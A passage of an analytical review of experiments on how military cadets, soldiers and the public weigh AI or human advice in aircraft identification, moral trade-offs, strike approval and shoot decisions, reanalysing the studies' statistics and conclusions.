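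Horowitz expects that, in the long run, training, generational change and everyday familiarity with algorithms will bring people's expectations closer to what the technology can do. In his account, people first overestimate a technology, then trust it too little after disappointments and accidents, and finally judge it about right. The 2022 study proposed a different path for individuals, from early distrust to later overconfidence. A society that is still overestimating AI may therefore contain many novices who have never distrusted it, because everyone around them already uses it.

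Everyday use may also teach people less than the theory requires. Someone can use a translation app or a chatbot for years without learning how often it is wrong, especially if they never check its answers. The nine-country experiment compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that anyone becomes better calibrated by learning more. People who seek out AI training may already have been more careful. To find out whether training itself helps, researchers would have to assign it at random and count how often people follow good and bad advice.

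## Military cadets: aircraft identification and a choice between soldiers and civilians

When Horowitz and Kahn tested the public, they assumed that ordinary adults would handle the aircraft task much as military personnel would. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets changed fewer answers than young people in the earlier survey and followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues think military education is a likely reason, but their data give this explanation little support.

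In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), cadets worked for three months with a robot or a human adviser and then had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. About half changed their choice on the adviser's recommendation, whether the adviser was a robot or a human.

### The West Point sample

Every West Point cadet must take an introductory course in international relations, so its students are a fair cross-section of the academy. The course director emailed 529 of these students, and 236 (45%) completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. Kahn and colleagues compared these 236 cadets with the 702 respondents to the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

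Kahn and colleagues thought officers might rely on AI too much because combat rewards speed, because officers know their own limits under pressure, or because few officers understand the technology. They also thought officers' training might make them more careful. In either case, they expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than the public.

| | West Point cadets, 2025 | Young public, 2022 |
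|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| AI background index (parts weighted equally) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switching rate | 14% | 23% |

The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and much less likely to call it sinister. But their net agreement that AI is dangerous (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) was 36, compared with 16 among the public. These differences nearly cancelled out in the overall trust score, so general distrust of AI can't explain why the cadets switched less.

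### Wrong advice followed and right advice rejected

Kahn and colleagues then counted errors in the easier rounds with AI advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Cadets were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice, and the difference is statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues fitted a model to only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for sex, age, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

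Even this comparison probably understates how well the cadets resisted, because they presumably started with more right answers to lose. If the AI was wrong in half of the rounds and first answers were as accurate as during practice, the cadets gave up 20 of about 199 right answers (10%), while the public gave up 143 of about 414 (35%).

The counts of rejected advice are much less useful because the cadets' count, like the public's, must include many rounds in which the first answer and the advice were both right. On the same assumptions, the cadets had only about 59 chances to reject right advice, not 229. Both groups have a rate of about 45% mainly because the AI was right about half the time for everyone and most people kept their first answers. The similar rates are therefore weak evidence for Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make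 them readier to accept good advice.

If the AI was right in half of the rounds, the remaining counts imply that cadets accepted about 29 of their 59 corrections and the public about 78 of 382. Cadets would then have been better than the public at both taking good advice and resisting bad advice. But the estimate is fragile, because the 29 would fall to 19 if the AI was right in ten fewer of the cadets' rounds. Counting only the rounds that began with a wrong answer would show whether cadets were less averse.

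### A second switching rate and the reliability label

Kahn and colleagues give an unexplained "baseline switching" rate of 6.5% for the cadets, as they do for the young public (11.6%). Both rates appear to be averages over the rounds with advice, because nobody could change an answer in the control rounds. For example, the cadets' 6.5% is about midway between their switching rates on the same measure with a well-tested adviser (8.5%) and with one still in testing (4.6%). Both baseline rates are about half of the 14% and 23% in the summary tables, so they must leave out some of the changed answers.

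The unexplained figures, 6.5% for cadets and 12.1% for the public, most likely count only the times when someone followed wrong advice. In the easier rounds with AI advice, that happened 3.9% of the time among cadets and 9.0% among the public. The unexplained figures cover all rounds with AI advice, easy and hard, so the rates in the harder rounds would have to be about 9% and 15%. That is a steep rise, but some increase would be expected because people could not check the AI's answer in those rounds.

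The measure could instead include every switch to the adviser's answer, right or wrong, but this fits less well. The counts for the easier rounds would then imply rates of nearly 10% and 14%, which are higher than the figures for all rounds. That would mean people followed the AI less often when the task was harder, the opposite of what Horowitz and Kahn found. A recount of the original data would show which reading is correct.

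The reliability label affected cadets much more than the public. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled well tested as when it was not, while young members of the public switched at almost the same rate either way (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of "justified confidence", meaning that cadets match their trust to a system's real accuracy.

The cadets evidently read and believed the label, but it was again unrelated to accuracy. Believing such a label is reasonable if the testing is genuine, but risky if a supplier exaggerates it. If the measure counts only wrong advice, the label nearly doubled how often cadets were misled.

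### Does military education explain the difference?

All cadets learn the basics of working with AI, and West Point's academic theme for the year leading up to the survey was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues argue that this teaching and wider training in high-stakes decisions probably made the cadets more likely to use AI appropriately. They acknowledge that they cannot prove this, but conclude that the results suggest "educational interventions and training can mitigate certain cognitive biases".

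The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) omits this caution. Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

All the cadets in the experiment had already received the training, so the experiment did not test its effect directly. The results include some indirect evidence, but much of it points to explanations other than training.

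The cadets were about equally hard to sway whether the advice came from an AI or a human. On the narrower switching measure, they switched 54% as often as the public on the AI's advice (6.5% against 12.1%) and 55% as often on the human's (6.1% against 11.1%). If lessons about AI were responsible for the cadets' lower rates, they should have been especially careful with the AI's advice. General military training could make cadets resist both kinds of advice, but so could anything else that makes people stick to their answers.

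Knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the difference either. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, and adjusting for it and the other measured traits barely changed the gap between the cadets and the public. After the adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 0.39 times the public's. Before it, they were about 0.38 times the public's, assuming that the AI was wrong in half of the rounds. The AI background index is a crude measure of understanding, but a large effect of AI education would probably have shown up in it.

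#### Skill at the task

The cadets' skill is a more promising explanation. A typical member of the public was right in 52% of practice rounds and had reason to defer to almost any competent adviser, while a typical cadet was right in 77% and had reason to want a much better one. The two groups could therefore judge advice equally well and still switch at very different rates. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that, like the cadets, civilians with perfect practice scores switched less than others and paid more attention to whether the AI had passed its tests.

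It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to skill. In the full public sample, each additional correct practice round was associated with 1.1 percentage points less switching on AI advice. The cadets averaged one and a quarter more correct rounds, which would account for only 1.4 points of the nine-point gap between 14% and 23%.

But five two-way questions are a poor measure of skill. Judging by the spread of the scores, about four-fifths of the variation among the public came from luck. If luck has no effect on switching, the true effect of skill is about five times as large, and the cadets' lead would account for about seven points. That is probably too high, because a lucky score can also make people more confident, but skill could still explain much of the difference.

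In the regression, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which seems to count against this. However, skill has two opposite effects on following wrong advice. Better performers hold on to their answers more firmly, but they also have more right answers to give up. Skill was also measured poorly, which would weaken any relationship further.

#### Effort, sex and nationality

Some of the apparent difference in skill between the cadets and the public may be a difference in effort. The public did barely better than chance even in the untimed practice rounds. People who click at random change about half of their answers. If a quarter of the public group clicked at random and the rest behaved like the cadets, the group's switching rate would be 23%.

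Random clicking can't explain everything, because the other three-quarters would then have raised the practice average to about 70%. But the cadets had volunteered for a survey from their course director, which may have made them more attentive.

Other differences between the cadets and the public group probably have smaller effects. Women switched about 3.5 points more often than men in the nine-country experiment, so the higher proportion of men among the cadets would explain about one point of the gap between the groups. The public group also came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country.

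#### The three-year gap

The researchers surveyed the public in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues give three reasons to think the groups are still comparable. Identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, so the task was equally hard in both years. The average person probably still knows little about AI. And the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training, which does not depend on when the public took the survey.

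The first reason addresses people's ability to do the task but not their willingness to take an AI's advice. The second is doubtful, as explained in the last section, and the third assumes the explanation the comparison is meant to test. Still, the cadets also switched less on human advice, and three years of news about AI would not obviously cause that. The timing is therefore a weaker objection than the difference in skill.

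Researchers could test the effect of education by comparing cadets at the start and end of their training, or by teaching half a class about automation bias and then testing everyone. Skitka's follow-up experiment in the flight simulator is better evidence that training can work than the West Point comparison is. In that experiment, teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed.

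### A moral choice after three months with an adviser

Researchers can score aircraft identification because each aircraft is either friendly or hostile, but Tossell and colleagues asked a question with no agreed answer. They studied 62 American cadets, with an average age of 19, who were taking a course in military strategic studies. The cadets were randomly assigned to work with either a humanoid robot (41 cadets) or a human (21) over three months of command-and-control exercises. Both kinds of adviser did the same jobs, including gathering intelligence, checking targets and analysing threats.

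After the final exercise, each cadet read about an imaginary war and chose one of five options.

| Option | Soldiers | Civilians | Deaths in all (roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All live | 6 million |
| 2 | Most die | Most live | 6 million |
| 3 | Some die | Some die | 5 million |
| 4 | Most live | Most die | 5 million |
| 5 | All live | All die | 4 million |

The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant option 5, and they chose again. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant option 1, and they chose a third time.

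The adviser gave the cadets no new information, since the options already listed the deaths. Its recommendation could only change how they weighed facts they already had, or make them feel they ought to comply. In the aircraft task, by contrast, a participant could reasonably think the adviser had noticed something about the plane.

### How the choices moved

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their choice. The rate was almost the same whether the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21) gave the advice. The median choice moved from option 2 to option 3, which cuts total deaths by a million but kills more civilians. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original choice.

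Tossell and colleagues say the other 14 made a lasting change by integrating the new advice. The final answers suggest that the first recommendation had very little lasting effect. Across all 62 cadets, only one finished closer to minimising total deaths than at the start, while 19 finished closer to sparing civilians. So at least 13 of the 14 moved past their original position towards the second recommendation.

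The published percentages also make it possible to follow individual cadets, which the drone study's reversal rates did not allow. After the second recommendation, 34 cadets changed their choice, including six who had resisted the first. The 62 therefore divide as follows:

| Changed after first advice | Changed after second advice | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 28 |
| Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 6 |
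| No | No | 26 |

If the two changes had been unrelated, only about 16 cadets would have changed both times. Some cadets therefore seem to have been much easier to sway than others, although the scale exaggerates the difference. Cadets who had moved towards option 5 had plenty of room to move back, but those who had stayed at option 1 were already at the end of the scale.

The rates for the robot and the human adviser differed by only about one percentage point, but with groups of 41 and 21 the 95% margin of error is about 26 points either way, so cadets might follow one kind of adviser considerably more often than the other. The result is still consistent with the nine-country experiment, the West Point data and the review by Zhou and colleagues, all of which found little or no difference between machines and people as advisers.

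### A return to principle, or following the latest advice?

Tossell and colleagues call the second change a "moral rebound", in which people comply at first and then reassert their own values when something prompts them. This is hard to establish because every cadet heard the case for minimising total deaths first and the case for protecting civilians second. A cadet who just adopted the adviser's latest position would have changed their choice in the same way as one who returned to a deeply held principle.

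Giving half of the cadets the recommendations in the opposite order would help to separate these explanations. If the cadets' own values caused the rebound, advice to protect civilians should sway them easily whether it comes first or second, and advice to minimise total deaths should have less effect.

The study also had no group that answered three times without advice. Some cadets might have reconsidered a difficult choice anyway, or taken the repeated question as a hint to change. Everyone who changed their answer after the second recommendation moved towards protecting civilians. Random second thoughts would not explain this, but taking the question as a hint might, because each repeated question came with a recommendation that made the expected direction obvious.

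Nearly a third of the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start, which suggests that the second recommendation influenced them rather than just letting them return to their original views. Hearing their adviser endorse a view they already leaned towards may have allowed them to take it further.

Tossell and colleagues recommend that advisory systems present competing values together instead of making a single recommendation. This would at least prevent people from being swayed by whichever message came last, but the experiment always presented the recommendations one at a time, so it did not test the idea.

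### What cadets said about the robot's moral authority

Several cadets denied that the robot was entitled to give moral advice. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Another wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." A third distinguished the robot's information from its advice, calling it "useful for intel" but adding, "I do not particularly trust it for advice."

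Cadets with a human adviser could be just as dismissive. One wrote of the adviser, "He's an idiot." But none of them questioned whether the adviser was capable of moral reasoning.

Despite these objections, almost the same proportion of cadets changed their choice on the robot's advice as on the human's. Tossell and colleagues do not report whether the cadets who distrusted the robot's morals were the ones who resisted it. Some may have rejected its authority but accepted its reasoning, because anyone can agree that fewer deaths are better without trusting the source. Others followed the advice only in part. One cadet chose "the next best option" because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

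The cadets' explanations changed along with their choices. Among those with the robot, the share who mentioned reducing total deaths fell from 49% after the first recommendation to 22% after the second, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Cadets said outright that they were following the adviser in no more than 8% of responses at either stage. Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advisers changed how cadets weighed the considerations and did not produce unthinking obedience. But the cadets explained themselves after choosing, and someone who had complied without being persuaded could easily have given the adviser's argument as their own reason.

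The cadets in this study worked with their adviser for three months, while participants in the other studies met theirs minutes before relying on it. The effect of this longer acquaintance is unknown, because no cadets received the same recommendations from a robot or a person they had just met. The cadets may also have known their advisers less well than the length of the course suggests. When asked to explain a choice, one cadet with a human adviser answered, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was", using the study's acronym for the adviser.

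## Soldiers deciding on strikes: evidence of reluctance to follow AI

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky found that Israeli military personnel approved strikes less readily when the intelligence came from an AI system than when it came from human officers. In an Australian experiment, trainee officers watched video clips and decided whether to shoot the people in them. Labels made to look like an AI's had no detectable effect on their decisions.

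Both groups look much less compliant than the drone participants, who reversed most decisions a robot disputed. But people can resist an AI without being good at catching its mistakes. The Australian trainees who paid so little attention to the labels also shot many people holding only a camera.

### Strike approvals in Israel

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI decision-support system for military targeting. They then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants assessed intelligence about a target from either the AI or human analysts and decided whether to approve a strike.

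In the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, researchers asked whether decision-makers would defer to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because of the AI's limitations and doubts about who answers for its errors.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when they expected high collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property). The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias in the experiments, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

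The finding challenges a common assumption among scholars of law and ethics that the human in a targeting process will approve whatever the AI recommends. Shereshevsky argues that these scholars often make this claim without evidence and overlook research on algorithm aversion in high-stakes decisions.

It also differs from the nine-country experiment, in which people followed an AI and a human analyst about equally often. Those respondents only identified aircraft, whereas the Israeli participants had to accept civilian deaths if they approved a strike. The Israeli participants also belonged to a military and worked with a realistic display. Any of these differences could have made them more wary of the AI.

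Participants had no first answer to reverse, because the AI or the analysts supplied the target. The experiments therefore measure how the target's source affects approval, and their results can't be converted into a reversal rate.

Shereshevsky reports the direction of the effect but not its size. The number of participants gives only a rough lower limit on the size. If each experiment had about 1,000 people, split evenly between the two sources and making one decision each, a gap of around six percentage points would be statistically significant. The preference for human sources could therefore be anywhere from modest to very strong.

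Participants may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them, as a reader commenting on the Schneier on Security post suggests. The reader quotes the article's reference to reports that many operators in Gaza approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

### Why expected civilian harm could widen the gap

The gap may widen because people become more suspicious of machines when more lives are at stake, but it could widen even if participants distrusted the AI equally in every scenario.

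Suppose that destroying a genuine target has a military value *v*, and that the strike will cause civilian harm *c* whether or not the target is genuine. If *q* is the probability that the intelligence is right, the strike is worthwhile only when

$$qv>c,\quad\text{or}\quad q>\frac{c}{v}$$

This simplifies the legal rule of proportionality, which prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The simplified version leaves out the added harm of killing the wrong person. The more civilians a strike endangers, the surer an officer needs to be that the target is genuine.

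Trusting AI less than human analysts changes an officer's decision on some strikes but not others. An officer might believe that human analysts are right 85% of the time and the AI 75% of the time. If the expected harm is a fifth of the target's value, the officer needs to be only 20% sure and will approve the strike whichever source the intelligence came from. If the harm is four-fifths of the value, the officer needs to be 80% sure and will approve the strike only if the intelligence came from a human.

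Accountability could produce the same pattern. An officer who approves a strike that kills many civilians may have to justify it to a superior or an investigator, and having relied on analysts may seem a better defence than having relied on a computer. Asking participants how likely each target was to be genuine would help separate the explanations. If they gave the AI's targets and the analysts' targets the same probability but still approved fewer of the AI's, doubts about accuracy would not explain the difference.

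The lower approval rate for the AI's targets is sensible, and not algorithm aversion in the sense used here, if the AI is less accurate than the analysts or participants have good reason to think so. Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky instead use the term for a preference for the human source, which is easier to observe.

The participants' caution resembles rules that Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have explored. They suggest that the law could presume an AI-assisted strike to be illegal when civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. The experiments give some reason to prefer a formal rule to individual officers' caution, since the extra caution about the AI disappeared when the display contained more detail.

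### Approving strikes and approving the right strikes

The reported results show how willing participants were to approve strikes, not how often they approved a strike on the wrong target. Some of the recommended targets may be genuine and others mistaken, and an approval rate counts approvals of both together.

In the invented example below, each source recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are genuine and 20 are mistakes.

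| Source of the recommendation | Genuine targets approved | Mistaken targets approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |
| AI, no explanation | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60 |
| AI with explanation, better judgement | 64 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 70 |
| AI with explanation, more approvals only | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |

Without an explanation, officers approve ten fewer targets from the AI than from the human analysts, which would count as aversion to AI in the Israeli experiments. They still approve 12 of the AI's 20 mistakes.

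"No evidence of automation bias" therefore has a narrow meaning here. A preference for the human source is evidence against automation bias if the term means deferring to a machine more than to a person. But the term can also mean relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and to test for that, researchers have to know how reliable the machine is and how often people accept its mistakes. They could measure this directly by giving participants a known mixture of correct and wrong recommendations, with enough information to tell some of them apart.

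Reluctance to approve individual targets may not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky is more worried that AI systems produce targets much faster than people do. In a hypothetical example, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If officers approved 70 of the 100 targets found by people, they would have to reject more than 99% of the AI's targets to keep the number of strikes the same. The additional targets could lead to far more destruction even if every strike were lawful, since the law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not attack everything.

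### What the explanations changed

According to the abstract, adding "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a system's output, reduced participants' aversion to the AI and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of its recommendations. Another reader's comment on the Schneier on Security post describes the added material as three points of source data in each strike scenario.

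Showing the evidence might help because officers can then judge it directly. An officer who sees only a recommendation has to guess how good the evidence behind it is, and may use the source as a clue. When the evidence is on the screen, it matters less whether a person or a machine collected it, which may explain why the gap closes.

But detail can also make a recommendation more persuasive without making it easier to check. Written explanations had this effect on inexperienced participants in Spillner and colleagues' German experiment. An officer who sees three plausible pieces of intelligence may feel better informed but be unable to tell whether any of them is true.

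In the last two rows of the table, explanations raise approvals of the AI's targets from 60 to 70, which closes the gap with the human source. Officers approve half as many mistaken targets as before in one row and two more in the other, so we can't tell from the approval rate alone which account is right. The gap could also close if additional detail made officers more critical of intelligence from the human source and lowered its approval rate to 60. Shereshevsky does not specify which rate moved.

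More thoughtful evaluation would be a good sign, but it wouldn't guarantee greater accuracy, because someone can think hard about misleading evidence and reach the wrong conclusion with more confidence.

The comparison may also be weaker than it seems. The same reader describes both experiments as comparing an AI with human analysts, with explanatory data only in the second. If so, the researchers randomly assigned the source of the advice within each experiment but not whether participants saw explanations, so any other difference between the experiments could have affected the gap.

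Chance could also explain a difference between the experiments. With the group sizes assumed earlier, each experiment's estimate of the gap would have a margin of error of about six points, and the estimated change between experiments would have a margin of about nine. A clear gap in the first experiment and no detectable gap in the second would therefore not show that explanations had closed it. The researchers would need to show that the two gaps differed significantly.

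A stronger test would randomly give some participants an explanation and others none, for both correct and mistaken targets. Explanations improve judgement if they raise approval of correct targets, lower approval of mistaken ones, or both. If they raise approval of both alike, they only make the system more persuasive.

### Labels on a gunner's screen: the Australian experiments

The Australian experiments varied whether the AI was right. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024, only four of whom reported combat experience.

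Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away, with orders to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the trainees were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and either clicked on the person who appeared, which counted as shooting, or let the clip run to its end.

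In half of the clips, someone in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot anyone with a rifle or gun and spare anyone with a camera or phone.

Some clips carried correct text labels, some carried wrong ones, and the rest had none. The labels resembled those of "vision AI", software that detects and names objects on a screen. Trainees saw the label at the same time as the scene, so the experiment shows whether labels changed the share of correct decisions but not whether any individual changed their mind.

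The labels had no significant effect on the first 54 trainees, who saw clear footage. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 trainees. They again found no significant effect.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Clear footage (54 trainees) | Blurred footage (27 trainees) |
|---|---|---|
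| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| All clips | 77.6% | 69.4% |

(Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present the figures for each label as results for the cabin clips only. They must cover all the clips, because they average to the overall totals, and trainees were right in only 61% of the clear cabin clips and 49% of the blurred ones.)

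In the blurred footage, trainees did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones. The difference was three clips out of 108, so it is almost certainly due to chance.

A simple calculation shows how much influence the labels could have had. Suppose that trainees copy the label in a share *d* of clips and otherwise decide for themselves with accuracy *a*. They will be right in

$$(1-d)a+d$$

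of the clips with correct labels and (1 − *d*)*a* of those with wrong labels. The difference between the two is *d*. Across both rounds it was about one percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. The labels may have had no influence, but the data are also compatible with trainees copying them in up to about 8% of clips.

That is a small effect at most, though it could matter in a system that processes thousands of targets. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, that the labels had "no real impact". Their 2023 pilot study had suggested that labels somewhat influence moral decisions, but they treat the later experiments as better evidence because those experiments controlled more carefully for other differences between the scenes.

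### Shooting people with cameras

The trainees had the most trouble with an unusually shaped camera, which the researchers chose to represent the unfamiliar objects that soldiers meet in real operations. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how often trainees decided correctly when a person in military clothing had a wrong label on the screen. In the clear footage, trainees were correct 94% of the time when this person held a rifle but only 32% of the time when the person held the camera, which means they shot about two-thirds of the people holding cameras. In the blurred footage, they shot about four-fifths.

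This contradicts the researchers' description of the trainees as hesitant to pull the trigger. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that in the clear footage, trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have fired. If half the clips called for each decision, as the design implies, overall accuracy would be 82.5%, not the reported 77.6%.

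The figures make sense if they describe the decisions trainees made, meaning that 96.1% of their decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of their decisions to shoot were correct. Combined with the overall accuracy, these rates imply that trainees fired in about 68% of the clear clips, shooting 97% of the armed people and 41% of the unarmed ones. In the blurred clips, they shot about 92% of the armed people and 52% of the unarmed ones. Both sets of figures also imply that about half of the people were armed, which fits the design.

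Trainees were quick to shoot, and they still shot unarmed people even though they decided independently of the AI. Correct labels could have helped most in the clips of people with cameras, which trainees often misjudged, but they brought no detectable improvement overall. The published models estimate a single effect of the labels for armed and unarmed people combined. Counting the shots at people with cameras separately for correct, wrong and missing labels would show whether the labels prevented any of these shots.

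### Why the trainees disregarded the labels

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees discounted the labels because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. The warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students also knew that their automated aid could err and still followed most of its wrong instructions in the flight simulator.

The trainees had a better reason to distrust the AI, because its labels were wrong about half the time. Many said afterwards that they stopped trusting it once they noticed its first mistake. The robot in the drone experiment was no more accurate, but participants there had to rely on their memory of photographs shown briefly, while the trainees could compare each label with the scene in front of them for up to 20 seconds. Some trainees found the clips too slow to create any sense of urgency.

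Some trainees may have mistaken correct labels for errors. A trainee who took the camera for a weapon would have thought a correct label was wrong, and might have trusted the next one less. In the clear footage, 19.1% of responses about correct labels described their effect as negative. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think these trainees had probably misread the scene. An AI that recognises unfamiliar objects better than its user could lose the user's trust when it correctly labels something the user has misidentified.

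Most trainees were also confident, agreeing after each clip that they had made the right decision even when they had not. Confidence was higher still with the blurred footage, where trainees made more mistakes. The blurring may not explain this, because the second group differed from the first in other ways. For example, 33% of the second group reported experience of similar scenarios, compared with 11% of the first. Whatever its cause, such confidence would give trainees little reason to consult a label.

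Even so, many participants thought the labels had affected them. For the blurred footage, they said in 45.2% of responses that wrong labels had a negative effect and in 22.1% that they had a positive one, although their accuracy was no lower with wrong labels than with correct ones. A label could distract someone or make them look twice without changing their final decision.

The AI's labels were no better than a coin toss, so ignoring them was the right policy, and the experiment can't show whether these trainees would reject a good AI. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend making the AI right 80% of the time in future experiments, so that ignoring it would lead to more mistakes. A trainee who is right 69% of the time, as in the blurred footage, would then have only about a 36% chance of being right when the label disagreed, if the trainee's mistakes and the AI's were independent.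 Trainees who still trusted their own judgment in most of these disagreements would be showing algorithm aversion.

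## Comparing the experiments, and how far they apply to real targeting

Online participants in the drone simulation reversed 67% of the answers a robot disputed, members of the public in nine countries switched their answers 23% of the time, and the Australian trainees hardly reacted to an AI's labels. These results differ partly because Holbrook and colleagues reported reversals as a share of disagreements, whereas Horowitz and Kahn reported switches as a share of all rounds with advice.

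### Putting the rates on one scale

Let *d* be the share of advised rounds in which the adviser disagrees, *R* the reversal rate, and *A* the share of answers that people change after the adviser has agreed with them. The switching rate is then

$$S=dR+(1-d)A$$

The survey's advice was right or wrong at random. An adviser therefore disagreed half the time with people whose first answer was right, and half the time with people whose first answer was wrong. This makes *d* one half, however skilled the respondents were. (Over 80,158 advised rounds, chance could have moved it by only a fraction of a percentage point.) With *S* at 23%,

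$$R=2S-A=46\%-A$$

The survey's reversal rate was therefore at most about 46%, and only if nobody changed an answer after the adviser agreed. If people did so 2.2% of the time, like the online drone participants, the reversal rate was about 44%. At the other extreme, if people changed their answers just as often after agreement as after disagreement, both rates were 23%.

At 46%, the survey's reversal rate would be about 21 points below the online drone experiment's and 12 points below the laboratory experiment's. The gaps between the raw figures are 44 and 35 points, so differences in counting account for up to half of the first gap and about two-thirds of the second. The same conversion gives the West Point cadets, who switched in 14% of advised rounds, a rate of 28% or less.

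The Israeli and Australian experiments can't be placed on this scale because their participants gave no first answer. The results from the cadets who chose between soldiers and civilians are only loosely comparable, because the cadets had five options and any who had already chosen what the adviser recommended had nothing to change.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Participants | Evidence in view when deciding | Adviser's accuracy | Feedback | Human adviser for comparison | Decision | Main result |
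|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students; 423 US adults | No, the symbol had gone | 50% on average | None | No | Enemy or ally, then fire or withdraw | Reversed 58% and 67% of disputed identifications |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Unclear for the second answer | 50% | Practice rounds only | Yes | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Reversed at most 46%; AI and human about equal |
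| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets | Unclear for the second answer | 50% | Practice rounds only | Yes | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Reversed at most 28%; AI and human about equal |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | Yes, the options listed the deaths | No agreed right answer | — | Yes | Soldiers' lives or civilians' | 48% changed their choice; robot and human about equal |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Yes, intelligence on the target | No split by accuracy | — | Yes | Approve a strike or not | Fewer approvals when the source was an AI |
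| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Yes, a video clip | About 50% | What trainees saw for themselves | No | Shoot or hold fire | No detectable effect of labels |

The two aircraft studies are the only pair of rows that differ in just one column, and they also differ in several ways that the table doesn't show. Explaining why one group deferred more than another therefore requires evidence from within the studies.

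### Why the results differ

Drone participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished, while the Australian trainees had the person and the object in front of them. Dobos and colleagues, writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, suggest that the AI's input made no detectable difference because the trainees were confident in what they saw. But people sometimes follow bad advice even when the evidence against it is visible. Skitka's students still followed 65% of the instructions that their gauges contradicted, which is close to the online drone rate. The students could follow an instruction without looking at the gauges, whereas a gunner watching a video clip can hardly avoid seeing the scene.

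The aircraft task is hard to place in this comparison. Kahn and colleagues treat the easier rounds as ones in which people could check the advice against the guide, but their example of the second-answer screen shows only text. If the aircraft was no longer visible by then, these respondents were also working from memory. Hiding one feature of the aircraft raised switching on the AI's advice by 3.5 points, or up to seven on the reversal scale, which suggests that poorer evidence increases deference. However, the harder rounds always came last, so the order may also have affected the result. No experiment has left the picture on the screen for some participants and removed it for others.

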